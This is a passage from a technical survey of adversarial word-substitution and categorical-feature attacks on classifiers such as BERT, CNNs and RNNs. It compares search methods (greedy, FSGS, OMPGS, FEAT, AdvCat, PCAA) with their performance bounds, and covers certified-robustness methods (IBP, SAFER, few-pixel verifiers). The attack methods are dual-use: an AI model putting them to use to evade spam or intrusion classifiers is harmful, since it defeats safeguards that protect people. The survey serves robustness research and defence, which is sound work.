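Limiting how many words an attack may change would also make a difference, even with no other constraints. Repeated random sampling changed 37.5% of the words on average, or seven or eight in a 20-word review, while full greedy search changed about two. With a limit of four words, random sampling's 98.7% success rate would probably fall sharply.

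### When greedy search is good enough

Full greedy search came within five percentage points of the best method in 12 of Yoo and colleagues' 15 experiments. The three exceptions were all attacks on BERT, and the largest gap was 11.7 points, on Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on networks like BERT may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy search usually does well, but they didn't test this directly.

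For long texts, even the full greedy search may use more queries than its extra successes justify. On Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, it succeeded on 93.2% with an average of 3,668 queries, while the fixed order by deletion succeeded on 91.9% with 364. Someone who needs thousands of altered texts to retrain a classifier can accept the few extra failures, as can a spammer with many messages to choose from.

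On short texts, beam search needs few extra queries. For the film reviews with WordNet synonyms, it raised success from 59.4% to 65.8% and the average number of queries from 69 to 303. Yoo and colleagues recommend it for inputs of a sentence or two, and a fixed order for anything longer than a few sentences unless the attacker has queries to spare. The fixed order is riskier for short texts with many candidates. With HowNet words, it succeeded on 53.6% of the film reviews, compared with 78.6% for full greedy search.

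## Search methods with a performance bound

Greedy search often comes close to the best method in tests, but some researchers have tried to prove in advance how badly it can do. Their proofs rely on submodularity, the property of diminishing returns introduced in the previous section. Let $g(S)$ be the most that an attacker can add to the confidence gap by changing only words in the set $S$. The function $g$ is submodular if, for any sets $X \subseteq Y$ and any word $i$ outside $Y$,

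$$g(X \cup \{i\}) - g(X) \ge g(Y \cup \{i\}) - g(Y)$$

For example, replacing "dull" might add 0.20 to the gap if it is the only change, but 0.12 if the attacker has already replaced "slow". In a spam filter that adds up word weights, each replacement adds the same amount regardless of which other words have been replaced.

Suppose the best $k$ changes would add a total of $\text{OPT}$, and greedy search is currently $r$ short of that. Making all of the best changes on top of the existing ones would close the shortfall. With diminishing returns, the gains from making each of those $k$ changes alone add up to at least $r$, so at least one of them is worth $r/k$ or more. Greedy search takes the largest gain available, so each step removes at least $1/k$ of the shortfall. After $k$ steps it has added at least

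$$\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] \text{OPT} \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \text{OPT} \;\approx\; 0.63\,\text{OPT}$$

With a budget of two changes the guaranteed share is 75%, and with four it is 68%.

### Which classifiers the proof covers

Lei and colleagues applied this bound to text attacks by arguing that the attacker's objective is submodular for two kinds of neural network. Both results hold only under strong restrictions.

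One result applies to a convolutional network that scores every window of consecutive words with each filter and keeps only each filter's highest score. For the result to hold, the windows must not overlap, the weights that combine the filters must not be negative, and no permitted replacement may lower any filter's response. The network must also omit dropout (randomly switching off units) and the final step that converts scores to probabilities.

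Even these conditions don't seem to be enough if a window covers more than one word. Suppose a filter scores one two-word window 0 and another 1.5, and replacing either word in the first window adds 1. Either replacement alone leaves the highest score at 1.5, but both together raise it to 2. The second replacement therefore adds 0.5 only because the first was made, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The problem disappears if each window covers a single word.

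The other result concerns a recurrent network that carries only one number from each word to the next. Two of its weights must be positive, and its activation function, which transforms that number at each step, must never decrease or curve upwards. The usual activation functions (sigmoid, tanh and ReLU) all curve upwards somewhere.

The networks Lei and colleagues attacked don't meet these conditions. Their convolutional network had three-word windows and used dropout while classifying, and their recurrent network carried 512 numbers instead of one. The 63% bound applies to plain greedy search, but their own attack picks five words at a time by gradient size. In the tests described earlier, that attack succeeded more often than plain greedy search and took roughly a fifth to a third of the time.

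Adding whole-sentence paraphrases had a larger effect than changing the search. When the attack could replace 10% of the words in a review, it succeeded about 5% of the time. Letting it first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences raised the success rate to almost 60%.

### When returns only partly diminish

Wang and colleagues object that forcing a classifier to be submodular limits its design and can make it less accurate. They use a weaker condition, based on the submodularity ratio $\gamma$. For a set of changes $A$ made on top of a set $S$, this ratio compares the gains from making each change separately with the gain from making them all together:

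$$\gamma = \min_{S,\,A} \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \left[ g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S) \right]}{g(S \cup A) - g(S)}$$

The minimum covers all sets $A$ up to a chosen size that share no changes with $S$. If $\gamma$ is 1, the function is submodular. If it is 0.5, some group of changes achieves twice as much together as its members do separately. Each greedy step then removes at least $\gamma/k$ of the shortfall instead of $1/k$, so the guaranteed share of the best result becomes $1 - e^{-\gamma}$:

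| $\gamma$ | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0 | 0% |

Wang and colleagues link $\gamma$ to how sharply the classifier's score curves. If the score always curves downwards, with a curvature between $m$ and $M$, then $\gamma$ is at least $m/M$. For example, if the sharpest curvature is four times the gentlest, $\gamma$ is at least 0.25. Ordinary neural networks also curve upwards in places, which weakens the bound.

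Unlike the full greedy searches described earlier, their version, FSGS, tests each new change together with every subset of the changes it has already selected, so it can drop an earlier change that no longer helps. The number of subsets doubles each round. For the 20-word sentence with 5 synonyms per word, four rounds take 100 + 190 + 360 + 680 = 1,330 queries, compared with at most 371 for the ordinary full greedy search.

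To reduce this cost, Wang and colleagues introduced OMPGS, which adapts orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that builds a solution one component at a time. OMPGS represents each possible word or code as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and temporarily treats these values as continuous to compute gradients. In each round, it runs the classifier only on the changes with the largest gradients. This search also has a performance bound that depends on the classifier's curvature.

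Their experiments compared an ordinary recurrent network with one trained to have only positive weights, a constraint that, by their analysis, makes the attack submodular. One task used network intrusion records, each with 20 steps and 1,103 possible actions per step, and the other used the medical records described earlier. OMPGS tested ten candidates per round.

| | Ordinary network | Positive weights |
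|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intrusions | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Average changes, intrusions | 1.52 | 1.01 |
| Accuracy, medical records | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| Average changes, medical records | 1.82 | 1.47 |

The attack needed fewer changes against the positive-weight networks, as the theory predicts. On the intrusion data, the positive-weight network's lower accuracy could also explain this, but on the medical records the two networks were almost equally accurate.

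However, full greedy search fooled both kinds of network on both tasks by changing a single action or code. When one change is enough, a search that tests every possible single change will find it, whatever the value of $\gamma$. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well greedy search combines several changes, which is the case the bound addresses.

### What the bound guarantees for one text

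In the three-change example from the previous section, changes *b* and *c* add 0.05 each alone but 0.60 together. The submodularity ratio is therefore 0.10/0.60, or 1/6, since no other combination gives a lower value. The bound guarantees that greedy search adds at least $1 - e^{-1/6}$, or about 15%, of the 0.60 that the best pair adds, which is about 0.09. Greedy search adds 0.35, but the attack needs more than 0.50 to flip the label.

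Even full submodularity would not guarantee a flipped label. With the same best result of 0.60, the 63% bound would guarantee 0.38, and the slightly better bound for exactly two changes would guarantee 0.45. The 63% bound would guarantee a flip only if some pair of changes added more than 0.79.

The theorems guarantee a share of the best possible gain, but an attack succeeds only if the gain passes a threshold, so an attack that achieves 90% of the best gain can still leave the label unchanged. The guarantee is also weakest for the texts where greedy search does worst. For the earlier review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", $\gamma$ is zero if replacing either word alone has no effect, so the bound guarantees no gain.

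An attacker usually can't calculate $\gamma$ for a particular text either. Its definition includes the gain from the best set of changes, so calculating it exactly would require already having solved the search. A lower bound based on curvature avoids this but requires reliable limits on the classifier's curvature.

### FEAT: treating features as slot machines

Bao and colleagues introduced FEAT to avoid the doubling of computation in FSGS. It uses ideas from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more. FEAT treats each word, or other categorical feature, as a machine, and the reward for changing it is the confidence gap plus one.

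The attack works as follows:

1. It computes gradients and selects the $L$ features with the largest ones.
2. It tries changing each selected feature and records the reward.
3. For $\tau$ rounds, it changes the feature with the highest upper confidence bound, a score that combines the average reward with a bonus for uncertainty.
4. It recomputes the gradients and starts again, until it succeeds or reaches its budget or time limit.

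The upper confidence bound for feature $l$ after $t$ rounds is

$$B_l = \bar{\mu}_l + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\, \bar{\delta}_l^2 \log t}{t_l}} + \frac{\log t}{t_l}$$

where $\bar{\mu}_l$ and $\bar{\delta}_l^2$ are the mean and variance of its rewards, $t_l$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $\alpha$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose that after ten rounds one word has an average reward of 0.9 from five trials and another has 0.8 from two, both with a variance of 0.01. With $\alpha = 4$, their scores are 1.50 and 2.17. The search tries the second word next because it knows less about it.

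FEAT has a different kind of guarantee, a limit on regret. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best feature in every round. If $\Delta_l$ is the average loss from choosing feature $l$ and $\delta_l^2$ is the variance of its reward, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\log T \, \sum_{l} \left( 16 + \frac{8\,\delta_l^2}{\Delta_l} \right) \; + \; \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 2} \sum_{l} \Delta_l$$

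for $\alpha$ above 2. This compares the search with repeatedly choosing the best single feature, not with finding the best set. In the three-change example, the best single change is *a*, so a search that chose *a* every time would have no regret and would still fail.

The limit is also too loose to be useful for a small number of changes. For $T = 6$, each feature worse than the best adds at least 16 × log 6, or 28.7, to the limit. But rewards lie between 0 and 2, so even six of the worst choices would lose at most 12 in total reward. Bao and colleagues set $\tau$ to about a third of the attack budget, which is two rounds for a budget of six words, so the search has very little information to average before it restarts.

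The proof also requires each feature's average reward to stay the same, but changing one feature can affect the reward for changing another. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the rewards are stable enough. As evidence, they report that the rewards of the ten most sensitive features varied by less than 1% of their average over a few rounds. Such small variation is hard to reconcile with a successful attack, because the reward includes the current confidence gap, which has to rise for the label to flip.

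### FEAT against attacks designed for text

Bao and colleagues tested FEAT on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. The attacks could change up to six words. TextBugger introduces small typing errors, while TextFooler uses the synonym lists and similarity checks described earlier.

| Attack | Success | Seconds per review | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 64% | 1.18 | 23 |
| TextFooler | 88% | 0.42 | 167 |
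| FSGS | 97% | 0.52 | 24,000 |
| OMPGS | 96% | 1.25 | 7,000 |
| FEAT, words selected at random | 90% | 0.14 | 2,057 |
| FEAT | 97% | 0.14 | 887 |

FEAT succeeded more often than TextFooler and took a third of the time, although it used about five times as many queries. It also had access to gradients, which TextFooler doesn't need. The paper doesn't report applying TextFooler's sentence-similarity rule to FEAT or asking people to read the altered reviews, so the comparison doesn't show which attack would succeed more often under the same readability constraints.

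The classifier was also a weak target, since it classified only 61% of reviews correctly. Moving a review from four stars to five counts as a success, and is probably easier than turning a favourable review into an unfavourable one. Bao and colleagues measured success over all the test reviews. If they included reviews that the classifier already got wrong, their figures would overstate the attack success rate.

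Differences of one or two percentage points in the table could be noise. When the budget rose from six words to eight, the reported success of TextFooler fell from 88% to 86% and that of FSGS from 97% to 95%, but allowing more changes shouldn't make an attack weaker on the same reviews.

FEAT's speed advantage was much larger on other kinds of data. On medical records, with up to six changes, it succeeded 94% of the time in 0.35 seconds, while FSGS succeeded 84% of the time in 482 seconds. OMPGS also reached 94%, but took 27.5 seconds. Bao and colleagues stopped each attack after 1,000 seconds, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed FSGS an hour per record and reported that it always succeeded. FSGS probably succeeded less often in Bao and colleagues' tests because it ran out of time.

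On intrusion records, with up to five changes, FEAT succeeded 92% of the time and FSGS 80%. On malware reports, with up to 14 changes among 5,000 features, the rates were 91% and 88%. A few features dominated the intrusion and medical tasks. Changing one step of an intrusion altered the classifier's score by more than 0.5 on average, compared with less than 0.2 for every other step. The malware features were about equally influential, and FEAT needed 5,923 queries there, compared with 111 for intrusions. Ranking by gradients probably helps less when no features stand out.

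### AdvCat's three black-box searches

FEAT and OMPGS both need gradients, so they can't attack a classifier whose parameters are secret. AdvCat, by Orsini and colleagues, needs only the classifier's label and confidence. It offers three searches, and lets the attacker choose between thoroughness and cost:

- FSGS tests every possible new change with every subset of the selected ones.
- Stochastic greedy search (SGS) does the same for a random sample of $r$ features in each round.
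- Upper-confidence-bound search (UCBS) tries every feature once, then repeatedly chooses the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Its reward is the score of the best wrong label.

Orsini and colleagues extend the bound based on $\gamma$ to any classifier whose score stays within certain limits of its linear approximation. If the best set of changes would tie the right and wrong labels, FSGS leaves the right label with a lead of at most $e^{-\gamma}$. This limit is 0.37 with full submodularity and 0.85 with $\gamma = 1/6$. The lead in the three-change example started at 0.50, so an attack that changed nothing would satisfy the 0.85 limit.

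For SGS, the corresponding limit is $1 - (1 + 1/\gamma)^{-2}$, or 0.75 with full submodularity. This limit can't hold for every sample size. Suppose an input has 1,000 features, the right label leads by 1, and only one feature can remove that lead. If the attacker may make one change and samples one feature, the average remaining lead is 0.999, which is above 0.75. Like FEAT's, the regret bound for UCBS compares the search with the best single feature.

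Orsini and colleagues tested AdvCat on LIAR, a collection of short political statements from a fact-checking website. They grouped its six ratings into true and false, then attacked six classifiers that were 57% to 62% accurate on the original statements. The table shows the range of accuracy after each attack and the number of queries that four rounds would take for the 20-word sentence. The SGS count assumes a sample of five words per round.

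| Search | Queries | Accuracy, up to 10% of words changed | Accuracy, up to 20% of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | 1,330 | 7%–20% | 5%–18% |
| SGS | 375 | 6%–16% | 5%–16% |
| UCBS | 104 | 12%–33% | 9%–27% |

At the 20% budget, the attacks made the classifiers mislabel about 56% to 92% of the statements they originally classified correctly. Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing because the attacks pushed statements towards the wrong label.

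SGS lowered accuracy at least as much as FSGS on all six classifiers at both budgets, even though its theoretical bound is weaker. Orsini and colleagues nevertheless describe FSGS as the stronger attack in general. Each search had 1,000 seconds per statement, so FSGS may have run out of time on some statements. The classifiers were also not much better than chance before the attack, so many of their correct decisions were probably easy to reverse.

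Orsini and colleagues call AdvCat domain-agnostic because its search works only with numbers that stand for the possible values. But language tools determined which texts the search could choose from. For LIAR, the replacement words came from Paragram-SL999, a set of word embeddings designed to place paraphrases close together. For longer news articles, the alternatives were whole sentences from SCPN, a neural network that generates paraphrases. The readability of the altered text depends on these tools, so a guarantee about the search doesn't improve it.

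AdvCat tested FSGS on system logs, where substitutions didn't require a thesaurus. The target, DeepLog, reads a series of log entries and predicts the next one. When FSGS could change up to five entries in each window of ten, it reduced the accuracy of DeepLog's top prediction to zero on logs from Hadoop, a data-processing system. Five out of ten is a generous limit, and the tests measured only DeepLog's output, not whether an intruder could produce those logs and still carry out the attack.

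### Searching over probabilities

Greedy and bandit searches choose changes one after another. Xu and colleagues instead assign a probability to each permitted value at every position in the input, then adjust these probabilities using gradients. Their method, PCAA, needs white-box access. In a film review, "dull" might begin with a 90% chance of staying and a 10% chance of becoming "boring", and the search could raise the probability of "boring" if that word tends to fool the classifier.

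If $\pi$ contains all the probabilities and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's error, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}\, \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left(\|x' - x\|_0 \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \delta$$

Here $\|x' - x\|_0$ is the number of changed words, and $\delta$ is a small permitted chance of reaching the limit $\varepsilon$. The attack draws altered texts from the final probabilities, so an attacker with a strict limit would need to discard any with too many changes.

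Drawing a word at random has no gradient, because a word is either chosen or not. PCAA therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax method, which replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of all the candidates during the search. PCAA also replaces the count of changes with a smooth penalty, to which a word with probability $p$ of staying the same adds $-\log p$. At $p = 0.9$ this is 0.105, close to the expected 0.1 changes. At $p = 0.01$ it is 4.6, although the word can count as at most one change. The penalty therefore discourages the search from making any change nearly certain.

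PCAA can raise the probabilities of several changes at once, which might help it find changes that work only together. In the three-change example, suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* have the same probability. If that probability is below one half, a small increase for *a* raises the expected gap most. If it is above one half, an increase for *b* or *c* raises the gap more, because the other change in the pair is then more likely than not to occur too. Whether the search finds the successful pair could therefore depend on its starting probabilities.

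The computation for each gradient step doesn't grow with the number of candidates the way the computation for an exhaustive search does. Trying every combination of 5 synonyms per word at four chosen positions takes 625 queries, which may require less computation than running PCAA. An intrusion record has 1,103 possible actions at each step, so the same search over four steps would take about 1.5 trillion queries.

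Xu and colleagues report that PCAA succeeded more often than greedy attacks and required less computation than exhaustive searches over the selected features. They use "optimality" to mean PCAA's measured attack success rate, not a mathematical bound on how far its result can be from the best one. PCAA can also alter many training inputs at once, which makes it practical to retrain a classifier on attacks against its current version.

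## What a failed attack shows about a classifier

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. It includes inputs for which the search missed a change that would have caused a wrong label. It is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Further attacks can lower this limit but not raise it.

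A certificate is a proof that no permitted change within the budget alters the label of a given input. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and have a certificate is therefore a lower limit:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, an attack flips 300 of those, and certificates cover 450. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%. The attack failed on the remaining 150 texts, but they have no certificate, so a better attack might flip them.

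The upper limit holds only if the attack makes permitted changes. If a replacement word reverses the meaning, the new label may be correct, so the change of label isn't evidence that the classifier fails on synonyms.

### How intervals produce a certificate

If each of 20 words has 5 synonyms and the attacker may replace any of them, there are $6^{20}$ possible texts, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids testing them one by one. It finds the lowest and highest values that each coordinate of a word's embedding can take across the permitted synonyms. It then uses these ranges to compute a range for every number in the next layer of the network, and so on up to the output.

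Take the earlier example of "dull" at (1.0, 0.0), with "boring" at (0.2, 1.1) as its only permitted synonym. Suppose a small network computes two intermediate values and a confidence gap $m$ from the embedding $(x_1, x_2)$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = 0.5\,h_2 - h_1 - 0.4$$

| | "dull" | "boring" | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
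| $x_2$ | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 to 1.1 |
| $h_1$ | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 to 2.1 |
| $h_2$ | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Gap $m$ | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.5 to −0.1 |

The gap can't rise above −0.1, so the text has a certificate. But the bound is loose because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.2, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be 1.0. The highest gap for a real word is −0.9. If the constant in the last formula were −0.2 instead of −0.4, the bound would be +0.1 and there would be no certificate, even though neither word would fool the network. The ranges tend to get looser with each layer, so IBP works best on shallow networks.

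### How far apart the two limits are

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) measured both limits on IMDB reviews. The attacker could replace every word with one of up to eight neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, subject to a language-model check, so the median review had $10^{31}$ possible versions. The upper limit came from the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 reviews.

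| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

IBP training minimizes the usual training loss plus the highest loss the intervals allow, so the network learns to keep its intervals narrow. Its robust accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of its accuracy under attack. For the network trained on randomly altered reviews, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

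Computing the certificates for the IBP-trained network took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same 1,000 reviews took over three hours. But each pass through the data took two to four times as long in IBP training as in ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

When the genetic attack fooled the IBP-trained network, it usually needed to change only a couple of words. Before the attack, the network's confidence in the right label had been above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

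In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) kept the budgets small enough to test every permitted text. They compared the resulting exact robust accuracy with accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose substitutions. The classifiers were shallow convolutional networks. Synonyms came from a paraphrase database, and each typing error replaced a letter with one specified neighbour on the keyboard. Adversarial training here means training on altered texts that HotFlip generates against the current version of the network.

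| Permitted changes | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 synonyms, short film reviews | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Up to 3 typing errors, short film reviews | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
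| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Up to 2 typing errors, news items | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

When words were replaced with synonyms, HotFlip's result was within about two percentage points of the exact figure. Each review had at most 5,136 versions. With typing errors, a review could have up to 1.4 million versions, and HotFlip missed successful alterations far more often. About two thirds of the reviews that survived the attack on the adversarially trained network had a successful alteration that HotFlip didn't find.

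Some of these misses were very simple. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 ways to make up to three errors. Changing "seen" to "sern" flipped the label, but HotFlip missed it. Exhaustive search also found that replacing "provides" with "gives" flipped the label of another review.

IBP needs only the equivalent of two runs of the network per text, whatever the budget. But it certified few texts on networks trained in other ways. Counter-fitted embeddings make the ranges narrower, and using them raised the share of texts it could certify by up to 33.2%.

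### Certificates from random substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, which doesn't require computing ranges inside the network. The method runs a base classifier on many random versions of a text and outputs the most common label. To create each version, it draws every word from that word's perturbation set, a list of up to 100 related words.

Replacing a word with a synonym changes the perturbation set at that position, but the old and new sets usually share most of their words. For each word $i$, let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its set that it has in common with the set of any permitted synonym. If the attacker replaces the words in a set $A$, the share of random versions that receive any given label can change by at most

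$$D = 1 - \prod_{i \in A} q_i$$

The text has a certificate if the right label's share exceeds the next most common label's by more than $2D$, where $D$ is computed over $A$, the set of words with the least overlap that the budget allows. Suppose the shares are 0.80 and 0.20, and each replaceable word has 95% overlap. With six replaceable words, the text has a certificate because $2D$ is 0.53, less than the lead of 0.60. With seven, $2D$ rises to 0.603 and the text no longer has one.

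The attacker in the *SAFER* tests could replace every word with a synonym whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.8. A smoothed version of BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. An ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews and 20.1% accurate under TextFooler. The 87.35% and 20.1% figures are for different classifiers, so they don't bound the same robust accuracy.

On Amazon reviews, certified accuracy was only 24.92%, though the two IBP methods scored lower, at 14.00% and 12.36%. The IBP method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.74% of IMDB reviews in these tests and 74.2% in their own, which permitted different synonyms. Certified accuracies from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

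Smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so it also works on networks that are too deep for IBP. But estimating a label's share to within two percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 6,600 runs per text, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because it relies on a sample. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, which also has to run many times on every text in normal use.

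For a convolutional network, raising the maximum size of the perturbation sets from 20 words to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews. Larger sets overlap more, so replacing a single word has less effect. At 1,000 words, however, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.54%, probably because the random versions had lost too much of their meaning.

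*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) criticizes *SAFER* for connecting unrelated words, and reports that gaining some robustness lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. Jia and colleagues had found a related problem when they considered treating all linked synonyms as one word. Following the links from word to word put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

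The 2022 paper's own method certified 90.58% of Yelp reviews and 76.45% of IMDB reviews, the best results reported in its comparison. The IMDB figure is lower than the one Ye and colleagues reported for *SAFER*, so the two papers probably used different tests.

### When the attacker uses other words

A certificate covers only the permitted replacements. In the interval example, suppose the attacker replaces "dull" with "tedious", which isn't on the list and has the embedding (1.2, −1.0). Then $h_1$ is 0.2, $h_2$ is 2.2 and the gap is +0.5, so the label flips. The certificate for "dull" and "boring" is still correct, but it doesn't cover "tedious".

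An IBP certificate might still cover an unlisted word. The intervals include every point between their limits, so the certificate also holds for an unlisted word at (0.6, 0.5). Coverage depends on where the word's embedding is, so a tester can't assume it for synonyms in general.

Many plausible replacements fall outside the certified lists. In the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 of the 50,000 words had no permitted neighbours. TextFooler and HowNet provide much longer candidate lists. A certified accuracy of 74.2% is no guarantee against an attacker who uses those lists, although the classifier may still resist many of the attacks.

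Adding synonyms to the list widens the intervals, so fewer texts will have certificates. Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown" token to every word's synonym set to cover unlisted words, but they leave testing this to future work. Jia and colleagues also leave insertions and deletions to future work.

Synonym lists can also include words that change the meaning. Certified accuracy is then still a valid lower limit for genuine synonyms, because the classifier was certified against more replacements than necessary. But accuracy under attack is no longer a valid upper limit, because the attack may have succeeded only by using the bad replacements.

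### Proofs for few-pixel changes

Exhaustive search is harder for pixels. A 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each pixel can take many intensities. Testing only extreme intensities would shorten the search but wouldn't prove robustness. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 altered images from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that limits how much each pixel may change. About 70% of the changes were as large as the limit allowed, and the rest were smaller.

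A verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, can instead represent all the intensities of a pixel as one interval, but it still has to deal with the number of pixel sets. Calzone (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, SPLASH 2023) solves this by using larger groups of pixels, chosen so that every set the attacker could change lies inside at least one group. For example, if the attacker may change two of the pixels A, B, C and D, the groups ABC, ABD and BCD contain all six possible pairs.

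Calzone tries to prove that the label stays the same whatever intensities the pixels in a group take. If it can't, it divides the group into smaller ones. When a group is no larger than the attack budget, Calzone uses an exact solver, which either proves robustness or finds an altered image that fools the network. The method is therefore complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time.

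*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which allows groups of different sizes. This made verification 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five.

Both methods let every pixel in a group change at once, although the attacker can change only a few. Suppose a group has 20 pixels, each can raise the gap by at most 0.05, and the gap starts at −0.60. Changing all 20 could raise it to +0.40, so there would be no proof. Changing only five could raise it to at most −0.35. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) added tighter bounds that use the limit on changed pixels, which made the leading verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests.

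*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) can also start from the whole image, fix one pixel as changed, and compute a bound for every choice of the others. Before verifying, the researchers ran σ-zero, a gradient attack, to remove images on which changing a few pixels could already fool the network. The number of images that survive σ-zero gives the upper limit on robust accuracy, and the number verified gives the lower limit. The table shows results for 100 images per network, with up to five changed pixels. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

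| Network | Correct, unaltered | Survived attack | Verified, 2025 method | Verified, FocusBranch | Average time, FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 68 | 9 | 47 | 192 s |
| The same design, robustly trained | 100 | 70 | 31 | 61 | 188 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 94 | 67 | 64 | 67 | 49 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 83 | 49 | 28 | 34 | 169 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger convolutional | 86 | 54 | 6 | 32 | 305 s |

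For the MNIST convolutional network, the two limits are equal, so its robust accuracy on these images is exactly 67%. For the larger Fashion-MNIST network, robust accuracy is between 32% and 54%.

The first two rows show that an attack can miss the benefit of robust training. The number of images that survived the attack rose only from 68 to 70, but the number verified as robust rose from 47 to 61. Some of the unverified images that survived on the first network may also have been robust, but too difficult to verify in time.

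With a budget of three pixels, FocusBranch verified every image that survived σ-zero on 11 of the 13 networks. On those networks, σ-zero had therefore found a successful change for every image that had one, but only the verifier could show this. With six pixels, large gaps remained between the number of images that survived the attack and the number verified. On the larger Fashion-MNIST network, 47 images survived and FocusBranch verified 4.

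Across 11 networks at five pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 surviving images, compared with 375 for the 2025 method and 100 for CoVerD. Each method had 30 minutes per image on a server with four H100 graphics processors. Part of the improvement comes from FocusBranch processing many subproblems at once, which the 2025 method can't do.

### Doing without a strong attack

Strong attacks and proofs both take time, so some researchers have tried to make classifiers robust using faster methods. The most common is retraining on altered inputs, as Samanta and Mehta did.

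Results from Huang and colleagues show that accuracy under attack can overstate the benefit of adversarial training. For film reviews with typing errors, the training raised accuracy under HotFlip from 36.5% to 74.9%, but exact robust accuracy only from 10.3% to 25.8%. The network had become more resistant to the attack used in training, but many other alterations still caused errors. For synonym substitutions, adversarial training raised exact robust accuracy from 69.8% to 74.6%, close to the 76.5% from IBP training.

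Training can also alter word embeddings directly instead of searching for substitute words. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a method that moves embeddings in any direction and a later one, iAdvT, that moves them only towards the embeddings of other words. Altering embeddings takes much less computation than running a word search during training, but a classifier that resists these small changes won't necessarily resist a full word replacement.

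Zhou and colleagues measure robustness and train for it without using any attack. Their measure, Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG), estimates how sensitive the classifier is to each categorical feature and takes the classifier's decision boundary into account. During training, they add a penalty based on IGSG to reduce heavy dependence on any one feature. On average, this improved accuracy under attack by between 0.4% and 12.2% over existing robust training methods, most clearly on data with many features.

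A measure like this avoids the problem of a search that stops too early, but it isn't a certificate, because low sensitivity to each feature doesn't rule out changes that work only together, like *b* and *c* in the earlier example. The evidence that IGSG training works also comes from attacks, so it has the same weakness as any other accuracy measured under attack.

### Recent vision models and large language models

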